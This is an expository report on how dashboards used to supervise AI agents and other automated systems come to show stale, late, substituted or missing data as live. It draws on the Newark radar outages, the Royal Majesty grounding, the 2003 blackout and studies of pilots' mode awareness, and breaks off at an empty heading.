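# Stale, replayed and degraded data shown as live on dashboards for supervising AI and other automated systems

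## What a supervisor's screen claims, and how the claim becomes false

People who supervise automated systems rarely watch the machinery itself. A grid operator works from a diagram of lines and breakers, an approach controller from a radar scope, and a supervisor of AI agents from a web page that lists what each agent is doing. Such a screen, usually called a dashboard, shows the state of many components in one place so that one person can decide when to step in. Its usefulness depends on the information being current, a condition that usually isn't stated on the page. A supervisor who reads "Agent 7: working" takes it to mean that agent 7 is working now, and acts accordingly.

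A dashboard implies that its figures are current, which can be false even when every figure was once correct. A broken sensor often produces an impossible number that a simple range check will catch, but an hour-old reading from a good sensor passes the same check because it was correct when it was taken.

### Three clock times and the age of a value

Each value on a screen has three times attached to it, whether or not anyone records them. The observation time is the moment at which a sensor or program registered the state at its source. The processing time is the moment at which a server received that record and stored it or combined it with others. The drawing time is the moment at which the screen displayed the result. Data age depends only on the observation time:

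data age = present time − observation time

Suppose agent 7 finishes a step at 14:02:00, a server stores the report at 14:02:03, and the supervisor's browser draws it at 14:02:04. Then the link between the agent and the server fails. At 14:10:00 the data is eight minutes old, but if the browser redraws the page every second, a "last updated" label based on the drawing time will still read "just now". A label based on the server's timestamp will also be misleadingly recent if the server rewrites its table every minute and stamps each row again. Both labels show only that the browser or the server is working, and give the supervisor no information about the agent.

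In older industries, data passes through many stages between source and screen, and investigators treat the whole chain as one system. The Swiss accident investigation agency SUST (2002) used "radar system" for everything from the antenna to the controller's workstation, including the links that carry the data and the software that combines data from several radars into one track per aircraft. Each stage adds some delay, and a later stage can keep running normally after an earlier one has stopped.

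Data is live if its age is below the limit set for the decision it serves, and stale if it is older than that, whether it is delayed or has stopped updating. The eight-minute-old status of agent 7 may be live for deciding whether to give it another job this afternoon, but stale for deciding whether to cut off its access to the payment system. The last known value is the most recent value received, kept on screen after updates have stopped. It can be very useful, as long as the supervisor knows what it is.

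### Four ways the picture becomes false

A display can freeze because the software that draws it hangs, or because the feed stops and the screen keeps showing the last known values. In August 2024, radar scopes used by controllers handling traffic for Newark airport, in New Jersey, froze several times, according to a New York Times article posted by PASS, a union whose members maintain equipment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the 2003 blackout in North America, a utility's alarm software stalled in a similar way without alerting its operators.

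Data can also arrive late while the screen keeps updating, which makes the delay harder to spot than a freeze. The Air Current's *FAA knew of potential for radar issues before Labor Day Newark failures* quoted an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the same Newark operation, who said a latency issue would take months to fix. An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers four nautical miles a minute, so a 15-second delay puts its symbol one nautical mile behind the aircraft.

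A screen can also show replayed or substituted data in place of a live observation. Replayed data is recorded data shown again, whether by mistake, by an attacker or by design, as in training. Substituted data is a simulated, estimated, commanded or self-reported value shown in place of an observed one. For example, a valve may appear as "closed" because someone ordered it to close, even though no sensor confirms that it did. Milanovski, who trains controllers at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tells a story in which the aircraft symbols keep moving after the radar feed has stopped. The story may well be fiction and is not evidence that this has happened, but it illustrates the danger of an estimate that looks exactly like an observation.

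Finally, part of the data can be missing without any sign of it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common format for AI agents to report their state, describes how this happens in ordinary monitoring software. Engineers build such software to tolerate some loss of data. It samples records, sends them in batches and exports them at intervals. A missing record may therefore mean that nothing happened, that the sampling left the record out, or that the agent has stopped running. A total of "0 errors" looks the same in all three cases. Monitoring with missing data is in a degraded state, meaning that the supervised system, or the monitoring of it, works with reduced function or missing inputs.

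### What a supervisor builds on the value

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, gave the standard account of situation awareness, which is what an operator needs to have in mind. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose a supervisor reads on her screen that agent 7 is working on an order (level one), concludes that the order is on schedule (level two) and expects it to ship by noon (level three). If agent 7 stopped forty minutes ago, her conclusions are wrong even if her reasoning at the second and third levels is faultless. More skill or experience at those levels does not help much, because nothing in the reasoning prompts her to check how old the first fact is.

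Automated systems add a further difficulty because the same system can behave differently depending on its mode, a setting that determines what it does unprompted. An agent that writes to customers might draft messages for a person to send in one mode and send them itself in another. Mode confusion is the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. It often leads to automation surprise, in which the system does something its operator did not expect, such as sending two hundred messages that she thought were drafts.

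A stale mode label leads to mode confusion because a supervisor who reads it correctly is still wrong about which mode the system is in. Experiments with pilots and other operators have found that mode confusion can also occur when the label is current. Live data is therefore necessary for supervision but not enough on its own.

### Newark: screens that went black

The controllers who direct aircraft in and out of Newark Liberty International Airport are based in Philadelphia. The FAA moved the work there from Westbury, on Long Island, in July 2024, but the computers that process the radar data stayed in New York, and telecommunications lines carried the data to Philadelphia (FAA, 2025). The picture on a controller's scope therefore depended on those lines.

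That link failed on 28 April 2025. The trade publication AIN (2025) attributed the failure to a burnt copper wire. An FAA official told a Senate panel that the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). A source told CNN that controllers had no radar for at least 90 seconds and no radio for a minute, but the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said they were without contact for 30 seconds. The controllers' union said its members had been "unable to see, hear, or talk to" the aircraft under their control, according to Versprille's *Newark radar failure left controllers blind for 90 seconds* (2025).

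Everyone in the room could see that something was wrong. In a recording that ABC News obtained, a controller tells pilots that three of the four radar screens have gone black. On the audio in Fox News' *Air traffic controllers react to FAA tech outage affecting Newark Airport*, a man reports that the scopes are out, so "they can't have anyone depart right now". The FAA then halted departures to Newark. The screens failed again for about 90 seconds at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May. In a recording quoted by KION, a controller told a FedEx crew that "our scopes just went black again" and passed the flight to another frequency.

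The pilots had less information. On 28 April the crew of a United flight from New Orleans called the controller five times before getting an answer, according to CNN. When pilots hear no reply, they can't tell whether the line is dead or the controller is busy.

A black screen is still dangerous. People familiar with the April outage told Versprille that controllers have no fail-safe when radar or radio stops and can only wait for it to return. Several employees went on trauma leave afterwards. Funk (2026) reported in *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights* that on 21 September 2026 the same facility lost its primary and backup lines together and had no radar or communications for hours, which brought Newark close to a standstill. But much of the disruption in these cases came from the protective response. Controllers knew they could not see, so they and the FAA stopped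 or slowed the traffic.

If the scopes had held their last picture for those 90 seconds, an aircraft at 240 knots would have ended up six miles from its symbol, and no controller would have had an obvious reason to stop anything. This is an inference, because the recordings show how fast people recognise a black scope but not how long a frozen one would have passed for a working one. A freeze may be easier to notice on radar than on other displays, because aircraft always move and a still picture soon looks odd to a trained eye. Intermittent data can also be easy to notice. On 13 November 2026 controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic reported intermittent radar and communications, and the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. A list of text labels offers neither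 clue, because "Working" looks the same after ten seconds as after an hour, and an hour may be normal for a long job.

### The running example: one supervisor, twelve agents

A supervisor at a wholesale company might oversee twelve software agents from one screen. Each agent is a program that uses an AI model and a set of tools to pursue a goal with some independence. Four take orders from customers, four read invoices, three plan deliveries and one checks the work of the others. The agents pass tasks among themselves, and the supervisor must approve any payment above a fixed sum.

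Gosmar and colleagues' draft of October 2026 gives a good idea of what such a screen contains. Its appendix has an illustrative dashboard, also with twelve agents, on which each row gives:

- whether the agent is running (for example idle, busy, paused or unreachable)
- its health, such as healthy, degraded, blocked by a provider's rate limit, or stalled
- the state of its task, including "awaiting approval" for work that needs a person's consent
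- its turn in any conversation among the agents
- the age of its last heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that a component is still running.

The rows that most need attention come first. An agent that has stopped reporting appears at the top, with its last known task still visible and marked as stale.

The draft is a proposal that no standards body has reviewed, and the dashboard's data are invented. According to the draft, most agent frameworks and monitoring tools already expose some kind of status, but each defines its own, so the same word can mean different things in different products. The draft uses "degraded" for an agent that works with reduced performance, for instance because it has fallen back to a smaller model. The definition above is broader and also covers an agent that cannot reach one of its tools and a dashboard that has lost one of its inputs.

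Gosmar and colleagues hold that reading logs instead of the dashboard works for supervising one agent but not many, and a rough calculation supports them. If each agent writes a ten-word line every five seconds, twelve agents produce 1,440 words a minute, several times what a person can read. The number of possible pairs of agents grows faster than the volume of text. Among n agents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 66 for twelve agents, and in each pair one agent may be waiting for the other. This is an upper limit; if all the work passes through one coordinating agent, only 11 links remain. A call that hangs may also leave no record in the logs, because the tracing software that many teams use exports the record of an operation only once the operation has finished.

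She therefore depends on the page, and each of the four failures can reach her through it:

| Failure | What she reads | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen display | Agent 3: working on an invoice | Agent 3 crashed twenty minutes ago |
| Late data | Agent 5: payment awaiting approval | A colleague approved it six minutes ago and agent 5 has paid |
| Another kind of data | Agent 8: healthy | One part of agent 8 still sends "healthy" while the part that does the work is blocked |
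| Missing data | No errors in the past hour | The monitoring software dropped agent 12's error reports |

The third row follows a mechanism that Gosmar and colleagues describe, in which an agent that sends its heartbeats from a separate thread can keep reporting good health while its main loop is stuck. They base this on how the parts work rather than on recorded accidents. They also cite research that attributes a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to misalignment between agents and to tasks that nobody properly verified or ended, but this does not show how often screens have misled supervisors. Their suggestions for future work include a small trial with two or three agents, in which the experimenters would deliberately delay a response and interrupt the status reports.

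The case that stale screens lead supervisors into error therefore rests on evidence from other industries, chiefly power grids, shipping, aviation, nuclear plants and missile warning, where public investigations have compared what operators saw with what was happening. The mechanisms carry over well, since an agent dashboard has the same chain of source, server and screen. How often the failures occur does not carry over, because control rooms have trained crews, certified equipment and decades of incident reports, and a company that recently started using AI agents may have none of these.

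## Establish what operators will fail to notice

Dashboard designers have to decide which display failures to leave to operators and which to detect automatically. The Newark controllers recognised a black screen at once, but failures that leave a plausible picture on the screen are harder to catch. In experiments with airline pilots, and in accidents where investigators could work out what the crew's displays showed, experienced professionals missed displayed information that they knew how to read.

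### Modes that change without an instruction

The psychologist Donald Norman described the mode error, in which a person takes an action that would be right in one mode of a device while it is in another. He wrote that one way to produce more errors is to "change the rules" between modes. In some text editors, for example, the same key inserts a letter in one mode and deletes text in another. Early research on mode errors dealt mostly with simple devices like these, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. An error therefore required an action, and the user usually saw the result quickly.

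Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, argued that this account no longer covered the problem. Their chapter in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's collection *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994) describes the flight management system of a modern airliner, which can follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. The system changes mode in response to events, such as reaching a set altitude, as well as commands. It also gives pilots at least five methods of changing altitude, at different levels of automation. A pilot can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing, because the system may change mode unexpectedly.

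Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, a single altitude selection changed the automation's mode, and the crew did not notice in time. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set before. At that point in the flight, the selection also activated a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits the crew has programmed. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not realise how close he was to the earlier target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

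To find out how common such misunderstandings were, Sarter and Woods collected airline pilots' reports of surprises and watched other pilots learn to fly highly automated aircraft. They then had 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of a cockpit's functions, and planted events to reveal whether the pilots knew what the automation was doing.

During a simulated aborted take-off, 13 of the 20 pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Three could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Only four managed the automation correctly, and one of them said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Later in the flight, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid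 a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 believed in at least one method that was wrong. When the simulator removed the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, about half did not know what the automation would do next, and many had difficulty detecting the loss.

These figures show that training and a correct label were not enough to keep pilots aware of the mode. They do not estimate how often pilots make such mistakes in ordinary service, because the researchers designed the scenario to expose misunderstandings. Pilots with more experience of the automation used its modes more flexibly, while less experienced pilots tended to rely on a single method in every situation, even where it did not suit well.

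Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings (1997) traced automation surprises to incomplete or misleading information exchanged between the crew and the automation, which leaves the crew mistaken about what the system is doing. The mistake can last a long time without any visible effect. Often the crew first notices it from the aircraft's behaviour, when the mode has already been wrong for minutes. This is a serious problem for a supervisor of AI agents, because the first behaviour she sees may be something she can't undo, such as a message that a customer has already answered.

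### What pilots look at

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) measured whether pilots check the mode display, the labels that show how the automation is configured. The researchers recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator and tested their understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode labels. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had just selected was active and missed changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these lapses partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and partly to automation whose state was hard to see.

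Such results need careful reading because where people look does not measure what they know. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and can be aware of something without having looked at the indication. Björklund and colleagues (2006), also using eye tracking, found that flight crews relied little on the mode labels and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways, so a pilot who rarely looks at the label may still know the mode. The 747 study, however, combined eye movements with the pilots' actions and tests of what they understood.

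The same caution applies to a dashboard's own records. A log showing that the supervisor opened agent 7's page at 14:05 is weak evidence that she noticed the page's mode label, and a record that she pressed an "acknowledge" button doesn't prove that she did.

It is sensible for pilots to look at mode labels so little, because hardly anything changes for much of a flight and staring at the labels would mean neglecting other work. Sarter and Woods write that pilots instead have to predict when a change will come and look at the right indication at that moment. This works for changes they expect. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, only five of the 20 pilots knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, was available.

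A supervisor watching a dashboard with twelve rows will probably look at agent 5 when she expects it to ask for approval of a payment, but not when a software update unexpectedly changes its mode.

### Steady reliability and passive monitoring

Operators also check a system less when it has given them no trouble. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied this with simulated flying tasks. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the automation missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constantly reliable automation detected far fewer of its failures. People detected the failures well when the gauges were their only task, so the gauges were readable enough. They missed more failures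 when they had other work to do and the automation had given them no recent reason to check it.

A rough calculation shows why checking lapses. If the supervisor reads all twelve rows every ten minutes through an eight-hour day, she makes 576 checks a day. If one of the twelve agents freezes once in 20 working days, she makes about 11,500 checks for each freeze and learns nothing new from nearly all of them. On almost every day of the month, it is reasonable for her to focus on the invoices in front of her instead. Telling her to be more vigilant does not change how rarely a check finds a freeze.

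Passive monitoring also makes it harder to take over once the failure is known. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system made some or all of the decisions and then failed. Participants who had only watched the system were then slower to make their own decisions, and understood less of the situation, than people who had been doing the work themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It was less severe for participants who had kept some part in the decisions. An agent dashboard that requires approval for large payments keeps the supervisor partly involved, although she may lose that involvement if she approves everything without reading.

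None of these experiments had participants monitor a list of AI agents. The tasks were short compared with a working week, and the participants knew they were in a study, which probably made them more alert than a supervisor on an ordinary workday.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is one of the most complete public accounts of a crew misled by a working screen. The weather was clear, and the only fault in the navigation equipment was a single cable.

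The cable ran from the antenna to the ship's GPS receiver, which calculated the ship's position from satellite signals. The cable lay exposed on the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, it had come far enough out of its connector to interrupt the signal. The signal returned briefly, then stopped for good at about 13:12 on 9 June.

The shipping company had set the receiver to switch to dead reckoning when it lost the satellite signal. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. On this ship, the estimate did not account for sideways drift from wind or current. The receiver still sent these estimates to the autopilot under the identifier for GPS. It flagged each one as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to read the flag. The autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send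 blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position.

The autopilot therefore steered the estimated position along the planned route while the wind and sea carried the ship itself to the west-southwest. The ship grounded about 33 hours after the final loss of signal, according to the clock times in the report, although the report's text says that the error went undetected for more than 34. Seventeen miles in 33 hours is an average drift of about half a knot. The ship was making between 14 and 19 knots, so the officers could not feel or see the drift from one minute to the next.

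#### The warning at the receiver

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second in total. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, and the officers probably could not hear the chirps from their normal position. The installer had not connected an external alarm to the switch provided for one.

The receiver's small screen then showed "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage, meaning that the satellite position was invalid and that the receiver was using dead reckoning. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them, even though they read the coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position. The letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the estimated coordinates had the same size and format as satellite coordinates. The crew had also seen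 the letters many times before, during brief and harmless interruptions of the signal, and the NTSB thought that they had perhaps learned to pay little attention to them.

At the main console, where an officer could spend most of his watch, nothing changed at all.

#### An alarm with only one source

During those earlier interruptions, a loud alarm had usually sounded on the bridge as well, and the map on the radar screen had jumped around. The officers came to rely on these signs. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this pattern in 1980 as an inversion of primary and backup, in which operators wait for the backup alarm and stop reading the instrument it was meant to support.

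The alarm sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from a position that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost perfectly as the ship drifted away from both.

At a drift of half a knot, the ship was more than 200 metres from its displayed position after about 13 minutes. An alarm using an independent source would have needed a wider limit, because Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, could differ from GPS by up to a mile in the open sea near Bermuda. Even so, a steady drift would have passed that limit in about two hours, leaving more than 30 hours to correct the error.

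#### Checks that repeated the error

The captain required his officers to plot the position by hand every hour, and he checked the chart and the radar map when he visited the bridge. Both showed the ship on course, but their positions came from the same GPS receiver. The hourly plots, though careful, could therefore not reveal a GPS error, and the agreement between chart and map probably made the captain more confident than either would have alone.

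The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which showed the true position when the crew checked it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at a steady drift the ship would by then have been about 14 miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who had the next watch, said he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS because he regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed. He did not know that the GPS had failed, so he did not use the backup.

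A depth alarm could have helped too. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the setting used in harbours to keep it from sounding continuously. At the usual setting, it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

#### Evidence outside the windows

As the ship approached the shipping lanes to Boston, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy that marked the entrance. At about 18:45 a radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he had predicted. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that marked a wreck. He could not identify the buoy by eye because of the glare of the setting sun, and he did not tell the captain or the officer who relieved him that he hadn't confirmed it.

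The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six, which kept Nantucket off the screen. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, later identified as being on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. A fishing boat called a cruise ship by radio and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, but the call did not sound urgent and came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond to the call.

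He never saw the next buoy in the lane. When the captain asked, he said he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. The captain's check therefore relied, indirectly, on the same broken receiver. The captain had the two receivers compared only after the ship ran aground at 22:25.

Meanwhile, an automatic log against the rear wall of the bridge recorded a speed of exactly 12.7 knots from the previous afternoon until the ship reached Boston on 12 June. The investigators used this frozen value to establish when the signal had failed.

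An agent dashboard can reproduce most of these problems. A supervisor who exports the status table to a spreadsheet every hour and compares it with the summary at the top of the page is checking the dashboard against itself, just as plotting GPS positions on a chart checks the GPS against itself. An alert that compares the agent's reported progress with a forecast based on its earlier reports will not fire as long as the reports are consistently wrong. A useful check on agent 5's "invoice paid" is a record that the agent did not write, such as the bank's.

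The case is limited as evidence because it is a single accident, and investigators who know the outcome can pick out warnings that were mixed with much other information at the time. The second officer's false statement to the captain was a different kind of failure, which better display design might not have prevented. The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them in it, deficiencies in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

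### The dispute over complacency

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argued that terms such as "overreliance" and "complacency" often only rename the outcome they are meant to explain. If the only evidence that the officers were complacent is that they failed to notice the letters on the receiver, complacency can't explain why they failed to notice them. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things that researchers can measure, that no observation could disprove explanations based on them, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. Complacency was their main example, and Dekker and Woods had made a similar case against "situation awareness".

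Loose use of these terms gave the critics some support. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist, opened Gilson and colleagues' collection by reviewing the definitions of situation awareness then in use, which included a kind of knowledge, a skill and a "sixth sense". In the same book, Sarter and Woods called the term just a label for various mental activities, such as directing attention and keeping track of several influences at once, and urged researchers to study those instead. A practical objection is that these terms can end an investigation too early. *Perspectives on Human Error* reports that after accidents people commonly blame individuals who were close to the event and then stop looking for causes. An investigation that ended with "the crew was complacent" would not have found the unread data quality flag.

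Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from performance, using behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings. If that is right, the reasoning is not circular, because someone can have poor situation awareness and succeed by luck, or have good situation awareness and still fail.

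Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is a good test of this reply. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what was happening, then compares the answers with the true state. In one of the experiments she reports in Gilson and colleagues' collection, pilots' answers were no less accurate when the question came five or six minutes after the freeze. In another, 25 former military fighter pilots flew 90 simulated air battles with up to three pauses and 30 with none, and the pauses made no significant difference to kills or losses. An experimenter can therefore find out that an operator has misunderstood the situation before anything goes wrong as a result. Sarter and Woods objected that the question reminds the operator of what matters, so the method measures what he can recall when prompted, not what he would have thought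 of unprompted. Their objection limits what the method can measure, but it doesn't restore the circular argument.

The complacency experiment withstands the criticism too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the reliability of the automation and counted the failures that people detected. Equal counts would have counted against the idea. So "complacency" is a fair name for the measured effect of steady reliability on detection when people have other work, but it doesn't explain a particular accident well, because nobody varied anything and investigators can only reason back from the result.

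The argument also affects what people try to repair. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two approaches to automation surprises. One looks for the fault in an individual's thinking, measured against how they should have thought, and the other looks at how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. On the Royal Majesty, the first leads to training and discipline for the officers, while the second leads to a receiver and an autopilot whose manufacturers had different ideas of how to report a failure, an unconnected alarm, and a handover in which the chief officer did not mention that he had not confirmed the buoy. Both sets of faults were real, but a dashboard designer mostly controls the second, and should write "the label is too small and looks the same in both modes" where an accident report might say "the operator was complacent".

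### Which failures to leave to the operator

The ratings below are judgements about whether a trained supervisor would notice each failure while she has other work to do and gets no alert. "Likely" means she would probably notice in time to act. Where a rating is based on an experiment, the participants were pilots or people doing simulated flying tasks, and applying the results to AI agents is a further inference. Only the first two failures are safe to leave to the supervisor. The others need automatic detection, even where a label on the screen already gives the correct information.

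| Display failure | Example with AI agents | Will she notice? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen goes blank | The page shows no agents | Likely | Incidents: the Newark controllers reported black scopes at once |
| Values jump about | Agent 4 flips between "idle" and "busy" every second | Likely | Accident testimony: the Royal Majesty's officers recognised a jumping map |
| A moving picture freezes | A live activity graph stops scrolling | Possible | Inference from the fact that stillness looks odd where movement is normal |
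| A status label freezes | Agent 3 reads "working" for an hour after a crash | Unlikely | Inference from experiments on monitoring reliable automation |
| Data arrives late but keeps updating | A payment still reads "awaiting approval" after agent 5 has made it | Unlikely | Inference; none of the experiments above tested it |
| The mode changes and only a label shows it | Agent 7 goes from drafting messages to sending them | Unlikely | Experiment: 747 pilots frequently missed automatic mode changes |
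| Reliable automation misses a fault while she is busy | The checking agent passes a wrong invoice after months of good work | Unlikely | Experiment: people detected far fewer failures when reliability had been constant |
| An estimate looks like an observation | Agent 8 reads "healthy" on the strength of its own report | Very unlikely | Inference from one accident, which the NTSB documented in detail |
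| Records are missing | "No errors" after the monitoring software has dropped them | Very unlikely | Inference; there is nothing on the screen to notice |

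## Trace the data path and find where false data can enter

A designer who wants software to catch frozen, late or missing data must first find where each can arise on the way to the screen. The designer can do this by listing every step from the supervised system to what the operator sees, and working out what each step would pass to the next if it failed.

It is easiest to start with one value that somebody acts on, such as "Agent 5: payment awaiting approval", and follow it back from the screen to the program or sensor that observed it. Anything that stores, copies, converts or combines the data counts as a step, including a person who types in a number or reads one out over the phone.

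When a step fails, the next one usually receives one of four things:

- the last value, because the failed step or a copy of its output still holds it
- a default, such as zero, "idle" or "in service", which the software fills in when it has no data
- an interpolation or other estimate, such as the dead-reckoning positions that the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver sent to the autopilot
- nothing.

The first three show the operator a plausible value. Receiving nothing is safer if the next step expects regular messages, because a gap then stands out. But if the next step expects a message only when something goes wrong, receiving nothing looks the same as normal operation.

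Whether anyone can detect a failure can also depend on how the step fails. Other software can easily detect a crashed program because it disappears from the list of running programs. A stalled program stays on the list but does no work, and a slow one delivers correct values late. The table therefore has a row for each step, showing its likely failures, what the next step receives, and whether anyone further along could tell the result from normal data. False data can reach the operator wherever nobody could tell the difference.

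### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout is a good case to practise on, because one set of accurate readings fed several displays that failed in different ways. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The main accounts are the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) and *August 14, 2003, Blackout* by NERC, the industry body that set the grid's operating standards.

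Sensors in FirstEnergy's substations sent readings to a control centre, where a group of servers distributed them. One program compared the readings with limits and raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a voltage went out of range. Other programs drew the operators' screens, moved the pens on paper charts, fed terminals at remote sites and sent copies of the readings to neighbouring grid operators.

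The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new readings built up behind it until they overflowed its buffers. Between 14:20 and 14:25 some of the remote terminals stopped working, which FirstEnergy later attributed to a similar backlog. The control room learned of this at 14:36, when a technician arriving for his shift found a dead terminal and phoned. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its work moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed at 14:54.

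Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff had restarted the primary server by 15:08. The alarm program was then running but producing no alarms. The staff believed they had fixed the problem because the startup checks showed that all the expected programs were running, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

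The computer staff learned of the alarm failure at 15:42, when an operator told them that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". The Task Force gives a different account in another passage, where the computer staff phoned the operators with the news. One operator also recorded in his log that the alarms were lost at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell when he wrote the entry.

Three of the 345-kilovolt lines carrying power towards Cleveland disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each after touching overgrown trees. The loss of a fourth line at 16:05:57 set off a cascade that cut power to an area with about 50 million people.

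The table applies the method to FirstEnergy's own equipment:

| Step | What went wrong | What the next step received | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation sensors and their links | Nothing | Current readings | None needed |
| Alarm program | Stalled from 14:14 | Nothing | None |
| Feed to remote terminals | Overloaded from about 14:20 | Nothing | Dead terminals, but at other sites |
| Servers to paper charts | Both servers down from 14:54 to 15:08 | The last valid value | A flat line on moving paper |
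| Servers to operators' screens | The same outage | New values, up to 59 seconds apart | Slow pages |
| Copies to neighbouring grid operators | Nothing | Current readings | None needed |

The screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds. FirstEnergy worked out the 59-second figure from tests after the event, so it is less certain than the clock times. The chart paper kept scrolling while the pens drew straight lines, much as a browser can keep redrawing an old status. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the frozen charts, although a recorded conversation from 15:01 mentions "flatlining".

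The readings stayed accurate for most of the afternoon. Dagle, in *What every power system engineer needs to know*, agrees with the Task Force that FirstEnergy's data still reached its neighbours normally. Other companies could therefore see parts of FirstEnergy's network better than its own operators could. A single row reading "FirstEnergy's computers: degraded" would have hidden this difference, so each branch of a data path needs its own row.

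Two safeguards failed because they worked at the wrong step. The backup server protected against hardware failure, but the fault was in the alarm program and moved to the backup with the transfer. The startup checks confirmed that the programs were running but didn't test whether a changed reading would produce an alarm. NERC concluded that a full test after the restart would have exposed the failure as early as 15:08. Even with that test, FirstEnergy's computer staff would not have known between 14:14 and 14:54 that the alarm program had stalled, because they had no software to monitor it.

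### Why silence looked like a quiet grid

Nobody can watch every voltage and breaker on a large network, so operators rely on alarms to show them where to look, and assume that nothing needs their attention when there are no alarms. When FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled, its operators received no alarms, just as they would have if nothing on the network had changed.

But even a quiet afternoon would have produced some alarms. NERC wrote that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the hour and a half or so before the operators began to suspect the alarm program. If the usual number was 40 in 90 minutes, and alarms arrived independently of each other, the chance of 15 minutes without any would be about one in 800. Real alarms come in bunches, so the true chance is higher, but the silence was already a reason to check by half past two.

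The operators had no display of how many alarms to expect, and a missing alarm doesn't attract attention at any particular moment. Some operators also knew that the alarm program was unreliable, and one told investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to be slow or to stop altogether. This did not help much on the day, because the screen looked the same whether or not the program was working. A heartbeat from the alarm program would have shown them whether it was.

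#### Calls that contradicted the screen

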